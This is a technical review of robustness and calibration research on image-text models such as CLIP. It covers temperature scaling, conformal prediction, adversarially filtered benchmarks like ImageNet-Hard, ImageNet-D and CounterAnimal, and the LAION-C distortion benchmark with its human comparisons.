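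Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) found in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* that a new list of classes mostly doesn't need its own T. For each OpenCLIP model, they fitted one T on ImageNet with a single prompt and reused it on three other tests with 10, 100 and 397 classes and various prompts. Each model's best T was nearly the same across tests and prompts, at about 1.55 for one model and 1.35 for another. The table shows the average ECE on the three tests, in points.

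| Image network | Pretraining data | No scaling | One T, fitted on ImageNet | Separate T for each test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 4.7 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 6.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 6.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC, 15 million | 26.7 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| ResNet-50 | CC-12M | 26.6 | 6.2 | 3.3 |

The two models trained on small collections are by far the worst without scaling. They also differ from the others in architecture, so the table alone can't show whether the small training sets or the architecture is responsible. The three tests don't include any of the four shifted sets.

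### CLIP models on the shifted sets

*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models and 32 fine-tuned ones with 127 other ImageNet classifiers on the shifted sets. Before any correction, the zero-shot models were not consistently better calibrated than the others. Those trained on an 80-million-image part of LAION were much worse calibrated than standard ImageNet networks, and models with similar accuracy could differ a lot in calibration depending on which part of LAION they were trained on. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reaches the same conclusion and notes that Minderer and colleagues' favourable result was based mainly on models trained on OpenAI's own data.

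Tu and colleagues fitted a temperature on half of ImageNet's validation photographs and tested calibration on the other half and on the shifted sets. After this scaling, zero-shot CLIP models became better calibrated than other classifiers of similar accuracy, including fine-tuned versions of CLIP. On ImageNet-A, the scaling lowered the calibration error of CLIP models but did not clearly improve the other models. The way ImageNet-A was filtered may account for part of this difference, since ImageNet-trained networks share more mistakes with the ResNet-50 used to select its images.

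The choice of prompt also affected calibration. For five of OpenAI's models, the single prompt "a photo of a …" gave lower calibration error but also lower accuracy than the usual 80 templates. Choosing the prompt by accuracy alone may therefore give less reliable confidences.

*An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) covers 35 image-text models and calculates ECE with 15 bins. After temperature scaling on ImageNet, the average ECE of the image-text models fell to about 5 points on ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, while the average for ImageNet-trained models rose to about 15. Some of the ImageNet-trained models, like EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, may have been underconfident on ImageNet before scaling, so correcting them there made them too confident elsewhere.

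Temperature scaling needs few labelled images because it estimates only one number. The calibration error (ECE) stopped falling after 40 to 50 images, although ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The images don't have to show the same classes as the test set. A temperature fitted on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, or on DomainNet photographs lowered the ECE on all four shifted sets. After this correction, models' average confidence also closely tracked their accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, with correlations above 0.90, so a tester could roughly rank models on unlabelled sketches.

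Tu and colleagues also calibrated without real images. They had GPT-3 write descriptions of each class and Stable Diffusion draw one image per class, then fitted T on those images. Across four groups of ImageNet-Sketch classes, this cut the average ECE from 17 points to 7. The ECE was highest both before and after calibration on a group of 17 kinds of living things, where it fell from 22 points to 12.

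They report much lower errors for MaPLe and PromptSRC, two methods that learn prompts from labelled pictures, 16 per class in this test. Scaling reduced the ECE of a ViT-B/16 adapted with these methods from between 2.6 and 3.6 points to about 0.7 points on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. However, each method's scaled results are identical to four decimal places on the two sets, which suggests a copying error in one of the columns.

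### The strongest current models

The studies above do not include today's strongest models, such as PE-core G, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3. The largest vision transformer in the 35-model study is OpenCLIP's ViT-bigG/14, trained on LAION-2B, and the study's SigLIP models are small ones from 2023. These studies therefore do not show whether one temperature also carries over from ImageNet to sketches for the newer models.

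Their accuracy still limits how overconfident they can be, because average confidence can't exceed 100% and so can't exceed accuracy by more than the error rate. For zero-shot PE-core G, this limit is 3.5 points on ImageNet-R, 7.4 on ImageNet-A, 11.8 on ObjectNet and 23.5 on ImageNet-Sketch. High accuracy doesn't limit underconfidence in the same way. Wrong labels also distort the measurement on ImageNet-A. If about 5.8% of the labels are wrong, as Volkov and colleagues estimate, a model that named every object correctly with full confidence would have an ECE of nearly 6 points.

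Users can't tell which answers to doubt from a model's low average overconfidence. If PE-core G were 99% confident in all 555 of its mistakes on ImageNet-A, any confidence threshold that caught them would also reject most of its correct answers. Checking for this would require the model's confidence on each image.

Tu and colleagues note that chat models that accept images, such as the open model LLaVA, have no built-in way to produce a confidence for each class, so expected calibration error (ECE) does not apply to them directly.

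### Why prompt tuning at test time can worsen calibration

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) makes CLIP's predictions more confident without access to the correct label, including the wrong ones. Suppose CLIP classifies 100 pictures with 50% confidence in each and gets 50 right. After tuning, it might get 54 right with 90% confidence in each. Accuracy would rise by 4 points, but calibration error would rise from zero to 36 points.

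In *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) found that TPT and two methods that adapt CLIP using a few labelled pictures all raised accuracy on shifted images but made calibration much worse. An earlier explanation, for ordinary classifiers, was that training enlarges the logits as a whole. Murugesan and colleagues show that this can't fully explain the problem, because adding the same constant to every logit makes them larger but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The spread of the logits matters instead. Multiplying them all by a number above 1 raises both their range (the highest logit minus the lowest) and the confidence. In their measurements, the size of the logits fell after adaptation while their range grew.

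Their remedy stretches or shrinks the adapted logits l so that they have the same range as the original model's logits l₀ for the same picture:

l′ = (R₀/R) · (l − min l) + min l₀

The lighthouse cartoon's original logits were 27, 25 and 18, a range of 9. Suppose tuning changes them to 30, 25 and 15, which widens the range to 15 and raises the confidence from 88% to 99.3%. The formula rescales them to the original range, giving 27, 24 and 18 and a confidence of 95.2%. This keeps the classes in the same order, so applying the formula after tuning doesn't reduce accuracy. The corrected model still inherits any miscalibration of the original, because the original sets the range.

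Calibrated test-time prompt tuning (C-TPT) keeps the text embeddings of the class names spread out while it tunes the prompt. Results from Huang and colleagues suggest that this can reduce accuracy. In their tests on a ViT-B/16, C-TPT scored 46.8% on ImageNet-A, 71.7% on ImageNet-R and 44.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, each one to two points below CLIP without any tuning. A-TPT, which also constrains the text embeddings, scored 51.7%, 77.0% and 47.5%, close to ordinary TPT.

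### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction avoids the question of whether 90% really means 90%. It returns a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the correct one at a rate the user chooses. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, state the guarantee as

P( Y ∈ C(x) ) ≥ 1 − α

where Y is the correct label, C(x) the set returned for image x, and α the error rate the user accepts.

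The simplest version needs a trained model and N labelled images it was not trained on. For each image, the user computes a score, for example 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct label. The threshold is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score. With 99 images and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest. If that score is 0.80, the set for a new picture contains every label with a probability of at least 20%, which gives one label for a clear picture and several for an ambiguous one. The method works even if the model is poorly calibrated, though a poor model gives larger sets.

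The proof requires that the labelled images and the new ones be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all of them are random draws from the same source. A threshold from ImageNet photographs doesn't meet this condition for sketches or overturned chairs, so the guarantee doesn't hold. The networks used to filter ImageNet-A gave the correct class a probability of at most 15% on every picture that was kept. With the threshold above, their prediction sets would contain the correct label for none of these pictures, compared with the guaranteed 90%.

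A user can restore the 90% coverage guarantee by computing the threshold on labelled images of the new kind, but the label sets grow long if the model does badly on those images. A small sample is also risky, because the 90% is an average over possible samples. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu note that a user with few labelled images may see coverage nearer 85%.

Their own method makes better use of scarce labels. Full conformal prediction uses every labelled image both to fit the classifier and to set the threshold, but it has to refit the classifier for each possible label of each new picture, which is too slow with 1,000 classes. Their method first rules out unlikely labels with a zero-shot image-text model, at an error rate of 0.5%, and runs the full procedure only on the rest. The error rates of the two steps add up to the overall α, and each ImageNet picture takes about 30 milliseconds.

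The guarantee covers only the average over all new pictures. If a user sets the threshold on a random sample of ImageNet-R, the prediction sets could contain the right label for 96% of the cartoons and only 84% of the origami, and still meet a 90% target if the two were equally common.

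## Harder sets filtered against newer models

By 2023 the strongest image-text models had little left to gain on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Several teams then built harder sets using the ImageNet-A method, with CLIP as the filter. They gathered or generated pictures, kept those that CLIP got wrong, and had people check the ones they kept. Scores on the new sets are low again, but the selection effect seen with ImageNet-A applies to them too, so it is unclear how much of each set's difficulty comes from the pictures and how much from the choice of filter.

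### ImageNet-Hard

Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard in 2023 from the four test sets in this report as well as the ImageNet validation set, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C, which adds artificial noise, snow, fog and blur to ImageNet photographs. They kept only the pictures that CLIP's ViT-L/14 labelled wrongly in all 324 crops tried in their zoom experiment. The model labelled 98.5% of ImageNet-A and 99.2% of ImageNet-R correctly in at least one crop.

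The first selection contained 13,925 pictures. CLIP failed on every crop of about 5,600 images in ImageNet-Sketch (11% of that dataset), compared with about 240 in ImageNet-R and 116 in ImageNet-A. Sketches must therefore have made up around 40% of the selection.

The team deleted 295 images that were impossible to classify, such as an all-black image labelled "great white shark". The first author then flagged 3,133 pictures with doubtful labels. Three students judged all of them, 38 others judged 50 each, and the team removed 2,280 of them. It also dropped 370 pictures from near-identical classes such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which left 10,980. Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of the remaining labels are still wrong.

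| Model | ImageNet-Hard |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (the filter) | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 2.0 |
| AlexNet | 7.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 14.7 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | 15.9 |
| ViT-B/32, trained on ImageNet | 18.5 |
| EfficientNet-B7, 600 pixels | 23.2 |
| EfficientNet-L2, 800 pixels | 39.0 |

AlexNet, from 2012, scores almost four times as high as CLIP, the filter model, although it trails CLIP by 19 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. All 68 OpenCLIP models tested score below 16%, about the same as a ResNet-50. The ranking evidently depends a good deal on how closely a model resembles CLIP.

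EfficientNet-L2 may lead partly because it takes much larger images as input. It was also trained on ImageNet's labels, and such models tend to repeat the labelling mistakes, which would raise their scores on a set with many wrong labels. All these scores date from 2023, so they don't cover SigLIP 2 or PE-core.

### ImageNet-D

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated the pictures for *ImageNet-D* with Stable Diffusion. Their prompts, such as "A backpack in the wheat field", combined the 113 classes found in both ImageNet and ObjectNet with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. CLIP's ViT-L/14 labelled 94% to 96% of the generated pictures correctly, compared with 75% of ImageNet.

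The team then kept only the pictures that four models all got wrong. Three were CLIP models (ViT-L/14, its 336-pixel version and a ResNet-50) and the fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50. In trials with one to eight filter models, each added model made the set harder for models outside the filter, but by less after the fourth.

Graduate students checked the pictures, then 679 Mechanical Turk workers did. A picture passed if people could recognise the object or the object could serve the purpose of its class. The final set has 4,835 pictures, of which 3,764 vary the background, 498 the texture and 573 the material.

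| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7 | 12.6 |
| ViT-L/16, trained on ImageNet | 68.7 | 9.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA (two choices) | 79.3 | 49.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (two choices) | 89.1 | 72.0 |

The last two rows are not comparable with the others, because Zhang and colleagues asked LLaVA, a chat model, to choose between the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP ranked highest. The first LLaVA did no better than random guessing, which would score 50%.

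As a control, Zhang and colleagues applied the same four-model filter to ImageNet's own photographs. CLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 11.1% on the photographs that survived, about half its score on ImageNet-D, and the chat models also did worse on them. They conclude that generated pictures can expose failures about as well as real ones. The result also suggests that most of ImageNet-D's difficulty comes from the filter, since ordinary photographs became at least as hard after the same filtering. But wrong labels among the surviving photographs may exaggerate their difficulty.

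*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on the 3,764 background pictures. CLIP's ViT-L/14 scored 17.6%. It should have scored near zero because it was one of the models used to filter the set, so the two teams probably used different prompts or class lists. A SigLIP model scored 59.4% without any special treatment.

Rubinstein and colleagues also cut out the objects with a segmentation program, enlarged them and put them on a plain grey background. This raised CLIP's score to 60.4%, or to 68.0% when they used the true label to decide which object to classify. Switching to a model from outside the filter's family helped about as much as removing the background.

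### How CLIP's errors shaped CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that the older test sets overstate CLIP's robustness because they were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models. Their own test set, CounterAnimal, targets associations that CLIP may have learned from the web, such as polar bears with snow.

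They made it in four steps:

1. They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, using class names from ImageNet.
2. They deleted photographs with wrong labels, damaged pixels, several kinds of object, or animals that were largely hidden or too small.
3. They labelled each background by hand, choosing from 14 kinds such as snow, grass, water and sky.
4. They ran a CLIP model (ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-400M) on each group and kept the animals for which its accuracy changed by more than five points between backgrounds.

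For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group. The set covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. This filter is milder than ImageNet-A's because it selects whole groups, so a photograph of a polar bear on grass stays in the hard group even if CLIP recognises the bear. The filter model correctly labelled 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

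The models choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and each animal counts equally in the average.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (the filter) | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, 384 pixels, DFN-5B | 90.2 | 83.7 | 6.6 |
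| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional design, and DFN-5B is a collection of image-text pairs that a trained network selected for quality. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP models to these changes of background. For example, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and the ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet score nearly the same on the easy group, but on the hard group ViT-L/14 scores 70.3% and ViT-B/16 scores 75.0%.

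Larger CLIP models and those trained on carefully selected data lost less accuracy. Adding more web data without better selection did not reliably help.

### Repeating the selection with a ResNet-50

Wang and colleagues also ran the best test of whether their filter produced this result. They repeated the procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of CLIP and called the new set CounterAnimal-I. The table gives the drop in points from easy to hard. The last two rows are this report's averages of their results for 28 CLIP models and 15 ImageNet networks.

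| Model | CounterAnimal (CLIP filter) | CounterAnimal-I (ResNet-50 filter) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI, 336 pixels | 13.2 | 12.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 13.6 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| Average of CLIP models | 17.1 | 15.7 |
| Average of ImageNet networks | 14.0 | 21.9 |

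The result reverses when the filter changes. CLIP models lose about three points more than ImageNet networks when CLIP is the filter, and about six points less when the ResNet-50 is. Wang and colleagues expected this, since different training data should teach different associations. They present CounterAnimal as a test of CLIP's particular weaknesses. It is useful for that, but it can't show that CLIP models generally rely on backgrounds more than ImageNet models do.

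Changing the filter raises the ImageNet networks' average drop by eight points but changes the CLIP models' average by little more than one. One likely reason is that the ImageNet networks were all trained on the same photographs, while the CLIP models were trained on several web collections and share fewer of their filter's biases.

The wording of the prompt also influenced the selection. When the team replaced its single prompt with OpenAI's 80 templates, the filter model's drop on CounterAnimal shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points. The team suspects that its procedure had fitted the prompt more than the particular model.

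### Backgrounds or harder photographs

CounterAnimal's hard group might also be hard for reasons other than its backgrounds. To look for evidence, Wang and colleagues retrieved the 100 pictures closest to each animal's name in LAION-5B, a public web collection, and counted the backgrounds. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list. This fits the idea that CLIP learned to expect certain backgrounds, although many of the counts are below ten.

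Removing the backgrounds eliminated less than half of the drop. When Rubinstein and colleagues placed the animals on plain grey, the drop for a CLIP ViT-L/14 shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. They used the true label to choose the object, but a version that didn't use it gave a similar drop of 8.8 points. They suggest that the hard photographs may simply be harder to classify.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, attribute even less of the gap to backgrounds. They sort an image's patches into groups of similar patches, hide one group at a time, and measure how far the similarity between image and text falls. They count an error as background-driven if the most important regions lie mostly outside the animal. CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but backgrounds drove only 6.2% and 7.3% of these errors. By that count,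 backgrounds explain about 1.4 of the 14.5 points between the two sets of photographs. Confusions between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs, made up 60% of the errors.

This probably understates the role of backgrounds. A network can attend mainly to a spotted cat while the trees behind it still determine whether the prediction is jaguar or cheetah. The grey-background test detects this influence and attributes a little over 40% of the drop to backgrounds.

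Some direct evidence also counts against the claim that CLIP is less robust. *From What to How* (2025) tests whether models can tell pictures of a class from pictures that only contain something associated with it. CLIP did better than linear classifiers on this test, but worse when a class name had two meanings or an image contained misleading text.

Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical argument too. Suppose there are two classes, and each picture has an object feature with mean +1 or −1 and variance σ², and a background feature with mean +μ or −μ and spread s. The background matches the class in a share p of the training pictures. They prove that, for a simplified linear version of CLIP trained on enough data, the error on pictures with the wrong background is at least about

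1 − Φ(κ), where κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) / √( (1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μp − 1)²s² )

and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If σ is 1, s is 0.5, μ is 2 and p is close to 1, κ is −0.4 and the model gets at least 66% of these pictures wrong. On pictures with the usual background, it gets about 98% right.

The theorem explains how CLIP could come to rely on backgrounds, but not why it would do so more than an ordinary classifier. In the paper's experiments with coloured digits, contrastive and ordinary training gave nearly the same result. With ten classes and a strong link between colour and digit in training, contrastive training scored 73.8% on digits with random colours and ordinary training 75.0%.

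### Newer sets and question answering

Agarwal and colleagues built a successor, COVAR, without selecting pictures by a model's errors. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put every object into 20 backgrounds, which gave 33,000 pictures. Changes to viewpoint, scale, rotation and other properties brought the total to 396,000. CLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 23.8 points lower on average on the pictures with new backgrounds than on the originals. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The editing may have distorted some objects, but the drop can't come from filtering.

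In 2026, Jia and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for difficult prompts instead of difficult pictures. The algorithm altered descriptions of ten kinds of animal, such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day", and favoured those whose generated pictures fooled a classifier. CLIP scored 38.3% on the resulting pictures, against 10% for guessing. SigLIP 2 did best in nearly all of their tests.

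*NaturalBench* (2024) applies the same method to questions about photographs. It starts from pairs of captioned photographs that CLIP-type models mismatched, meaning that a model preferred the other picture's caption. ChatGPT wrote two questions for each pair, each with opposite answers for the two pictures, and a question was kept only if two people agreed on its answers. The English part has 7,600 combinations of picture and question. A model earns a point only if it answers both questions correctly for both pictures, so always answering "yes" scores zero and random guessing scores 6.3%. People score 92.1%, GPT-4o 39.6%, and OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, 55.1%. Much of the problem is that models tend to give the same answer for both pictures. Adjusting the decision threshold so that GPT-4o had to give each answer twice across a pair's four picture-question combinations raised its score from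 40.5% to 75.6%.

### What repeated filtering can show

The next table gives the highest score on each set among the results above. It leaves out two-choice tests and scores that depended on cut-out objects.

| Set | Highest score | Model | Year of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Hard | 39.0 | EfficientNet-L2 | 2023 |
| ImageNet-D, backgrounds | 59.4 | SigLIP | 2025 |
| CounterAnimal, hard group | 88.0 | CLIP ViT-H/14 (80 templates) | 2024 |
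| NaturalBench | 55.1 | OpenAI o3 | 2025 |

CounterAnimal was hardly difficult for the best models even when it came out. Its filter did not remove individual photographs that CLIP could recognise, and larger CLIP models had already overcome much of the weakness it was designed to test. ImageNet-D stayed difficult for CLIP longer than for SigLIP. On NaturalBench, the best score rose by about 15 points between GPT-4o and o3 but remained far below human performance. On ImageNet-A, by comparison, the best score rose from about 2% to 77% in less than two years.

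These rates are weak evidence of how fast models are improving. The same CLIP model scored 96% on ImageNet-D's unfiltered background pictures and almost zero on the filtered ones, though the pictures were of the same kind. A low score on a new set therefore doesn't show that progress has stalled, and part of the first large rise may be as misleading as it was on ImageNet-A.

Filtering raised the share of wrong labels in ImageNet-A, and a better filter raises it further. Let ε be the share of wrong labels among the collected pictures and e the filter's error rate on the correctly labelled ones. If the filter gets nearly all the mislabelled pictures "wrong", the share of wrong labels in the filtered set is

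ε / ( ε + (1 − ε)e )

In the earlier example, where 1% of labels were wrong at the start and the model's error rate was 10%, wrong labels made up 9% of the images the model failed on. That share rises to 17% at an error rate of 5%, and to 50% at 1%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) also warns that screening images by model failure enriches benchmarks for label errors. In ImageNet-Hard, more than a quarter of the 13,630 images that entered the label check were either deleted for doubtful labels or are estimated to remain in the set with label errors. Each new round of filtering therefore needs more careful human checking than the last.

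Refiltered sets are better for finding specific weaknesses, such as CLIP's trouble recognizing a vulture in a tree, than for measuring progress. Researchers can also use them to compare models fairly if none is closely related to the model used for filtering. To measure progress, they would also need each model's accuracy on the whole collection before filtering, as Zhang and colleagues report for CLIP, or on a random sample of it with checked labels.

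## LAION-C and distortions meant to be absent from the web

Besides filtering against newer models, researchers can renew a benchmark by making images unlike anything in the training data. Li and colleagues tried this in 2025 with LAION-C, a set of ordinary photographs altered by six artificial distortions that should be rare even among billions of web pictures.

### Why ImageNet-C is no longer unfamiliar

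LAION-C is meant to succeed ImageNet-C, a 2019 set of ImageNet photographs artificially corrupted in 15 ways, each at five strengths. Classifiers trained on clean ImageNet photographs had seen few such images, so a high score on ImageNet-C meant that a model could handle unfamiliar distortions.

Web collections, however, are full of blurred, grainy and heavily compressed pictures. When Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, they easily found similar images. They argue that CLIP's advantage on ImageNet-C may come from such pictures in its training data, just as domain contamination explains much of its advantage on ImageNet-R.

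Networks trained on generated images, which are usually clean, offer some support. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compares a ResNet-50 trained on real images with one trained on generated images. Shot noise, which looks like the grain in a photo taken in poor light, lowered accuracy from 80% to 56% for the network trained on real images and from 43% to 5% for the other. The paper attributes the difference to real photographs already containing such corruptions. If so, ImageNet-C was never completely unfamiliar to networks trained on ImageNet either.

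Familiar corruptions can still be difficult. Results in *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) imply that zero-shot CLIP scores about 24.5% on ImageNet-C. In *Back to Source*, Yang, Chen and Huang (2026) measured 49.8% at the highest corruption strength for a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. The two papers may have used different settings, but having some training pictures with noise and blur evidently isn't enough for a model to handle them well.

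In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) found that mild corruption can raise accuracy, partly by changing unstable wrong answers to right ones. They saw this across 13 models that combine images and text. They had selected pictures on which corruption changes a model's predictions, so such changes are probably less common on ordinary pictures.

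### Six distortions at five strengths

Li and colleagues grouped 285 of ImageNet's classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat, chair, fish and tool, because people can't easily choose among hundreds of classes in an experiment. They discarded validation photographs that showed objects from more than one broad class and kept 273 for each. They then applied every distortion at every strength:

| Distortion | Effect on the photograph | Weakest to strongest |
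|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a piece of another photograph of similar colour | Tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Shifts random rectangles sideways and moves the colour channels apart | 4 to 20 rectangles |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent line segments | 224 to 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with squares, circles, stars and other shapes | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
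| Stickers | Covers it with 16-pixel patches of other photographs | 100 to 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of a 14 × 14 grid in a checkerboard pattern | Changes of 50 to as much as 255, on a scale of 0 to 255 |

This gives 16 × 273 × 6 × 5 = 131,040 images, enough for a three-point difference between models to be statistically significant. The shapes and stickers hide more than 60% of the object at the weakest strength and more than 90% at the strongest.

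The researchers set the distortion strengths so that accuracy would fall from nearly perfect to chance, which is about 6% with 16 classes. At the highest strength, either people or a ViT-B scored no better than chance. The researchers had also started with a larger pool of distortions and kept those that were hard for models in early tests. This mild filtering means that low scores on LAION-C are partly a result of its design.

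### Three checks that the images are unfamiliar

The search of LAION-400M shows that ImageNet-C's corruptions occur on the web, but not that the new distortions are absent from it. Photographic mosaics and glitch art are both established styles, and the code for the glitched images is inspired by a public program for making such images. Li and colleagues claim only that distortions as extreme as theirs are rare.

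Their second check measures difficulty. They made a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes as LAION-C and ran the same models on both. Average accuracy stayed near or above 60% at every distortion strength on ImageNet-C but fell much further on LAION-C. But a picture can be hard either because a model has never seen anything like it or because the distortion has destroyed most of the information. A completely black image, for example, would be hard for every model, however many black images it had trained on.

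The third check compares the images' embeddings. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) treats each collection's embeddings as a cloud of points and compares the clouds' centres and shapes. If the clouds have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Using a CLIP model to produce the embeddings, Li and colleagues found a distance from LAION of about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. LAION-C is therefore less like the typical LAION picture.

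However, FID is poor at detecting small groups of similar pictures. Suppose each embedding is a single number, with mean 0 for the training pictures, mean 8 for the test pictures, and standard deviation 1 for both. The FID is then 8² = 64. If one training picture in a thousand came from the test distribution, the FID would fall only to about 63.9, even though a collection of 400 million would contain 400,000 such pictures.

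The three checks don't show whether pictures in the training data help a model with these distortions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues answered that question for renditions by removing renditions from the training data and training again. Li and colleagues point out that distortions are harder to define precisely enough for such a test.

### Scores of models and people

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on the full set, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google chat model, on a subset of 48,000 images. For comparison, 19 university students sat in a darkened booth, saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and had two more seconds to click one of 16 icons. They earned a bonus for high accuracy and practiced only on distortions that weren't in the test.

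Each student classified 600 pictures, which makes 11,400 answers in all. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths.

| | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA (giant) | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 | 67.5 |
| EVA-02 (large) | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 93.6 | 66.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned | 52.6 | 68.2 | 49.8 | 55.4 | 22.4 | 98.6 | 57.8 |
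| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 80.1 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 84.4 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 | 19.9 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 63.4 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.1 | 47.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people on unfamiliar images, where people were far ahead a few years earlier. The averages support this, but the models' lead comes from three of the distortions: shapes, stickers and the checkerboard. EVA-02 averages 70.2% on those, compared with 46.5% for the best people. On mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, the best people average 64.0% and EVA-02 averages 63.3%.

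Models may win on the covered pictures by using the background that is still visible. A strip of water is a good clue to a boat or a fish, and all the vision models in the table learned from ImageNet photographs. The EVA models also learned during pretraining to fill in hidden parts of pictures, which Li and colleagues suggest may help when shapes or stickers hide the object.

The human scores come from only about six people per distortion, because each student saw two of the six. The 55.2% for the "best person" combines the best scores of several students. A larger group would probably have included someone better.

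### The spread between models

Li and colleagues also argue that LAION-C separates models better than older test sets do. Across nine models pretrained on LAION-2B, they report that scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10 on other common test sets.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the nine models were scored at all five distortion strengths, while most of the older sets have only one. Varying the strength alone can produce a spread this large. A CLIP ViT-H/14 fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 89%, 72%, 36%, 14% and 15% on the five strengths of the mosaic distortion, a standard deviation of 30 points.

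In the main results, four models pretrained on LAION-2B average 36.4%, 42.3%, 54.8% and 57.3% on LAION-C. Their standard deviation is about 10 points, no more than on the older sets. But their scores span 21 points on LAION-C and only about three on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so LAION-C does separate them well.

ImageNet-C and LAION-C rank models in mostly the same order. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.66, which means the benchmarks put about 83% of model pairs in the same order.

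The fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 scored nearly three times as high as a ResNet-50 on LAION-C, which suggests that its advantage extends to pictures unlike those it trained on. But a ViT-B/16 pretrained only on ImageNet-21K scored 47.1%, compared with 36.4% for a ViT-B/32 pretrained on LAION-2B. The two models are almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photos, and after resizing, their patches cover similar areas of the picture. Pretraining on two billion web images was therefore not enough by itself to give a model the advantage here.

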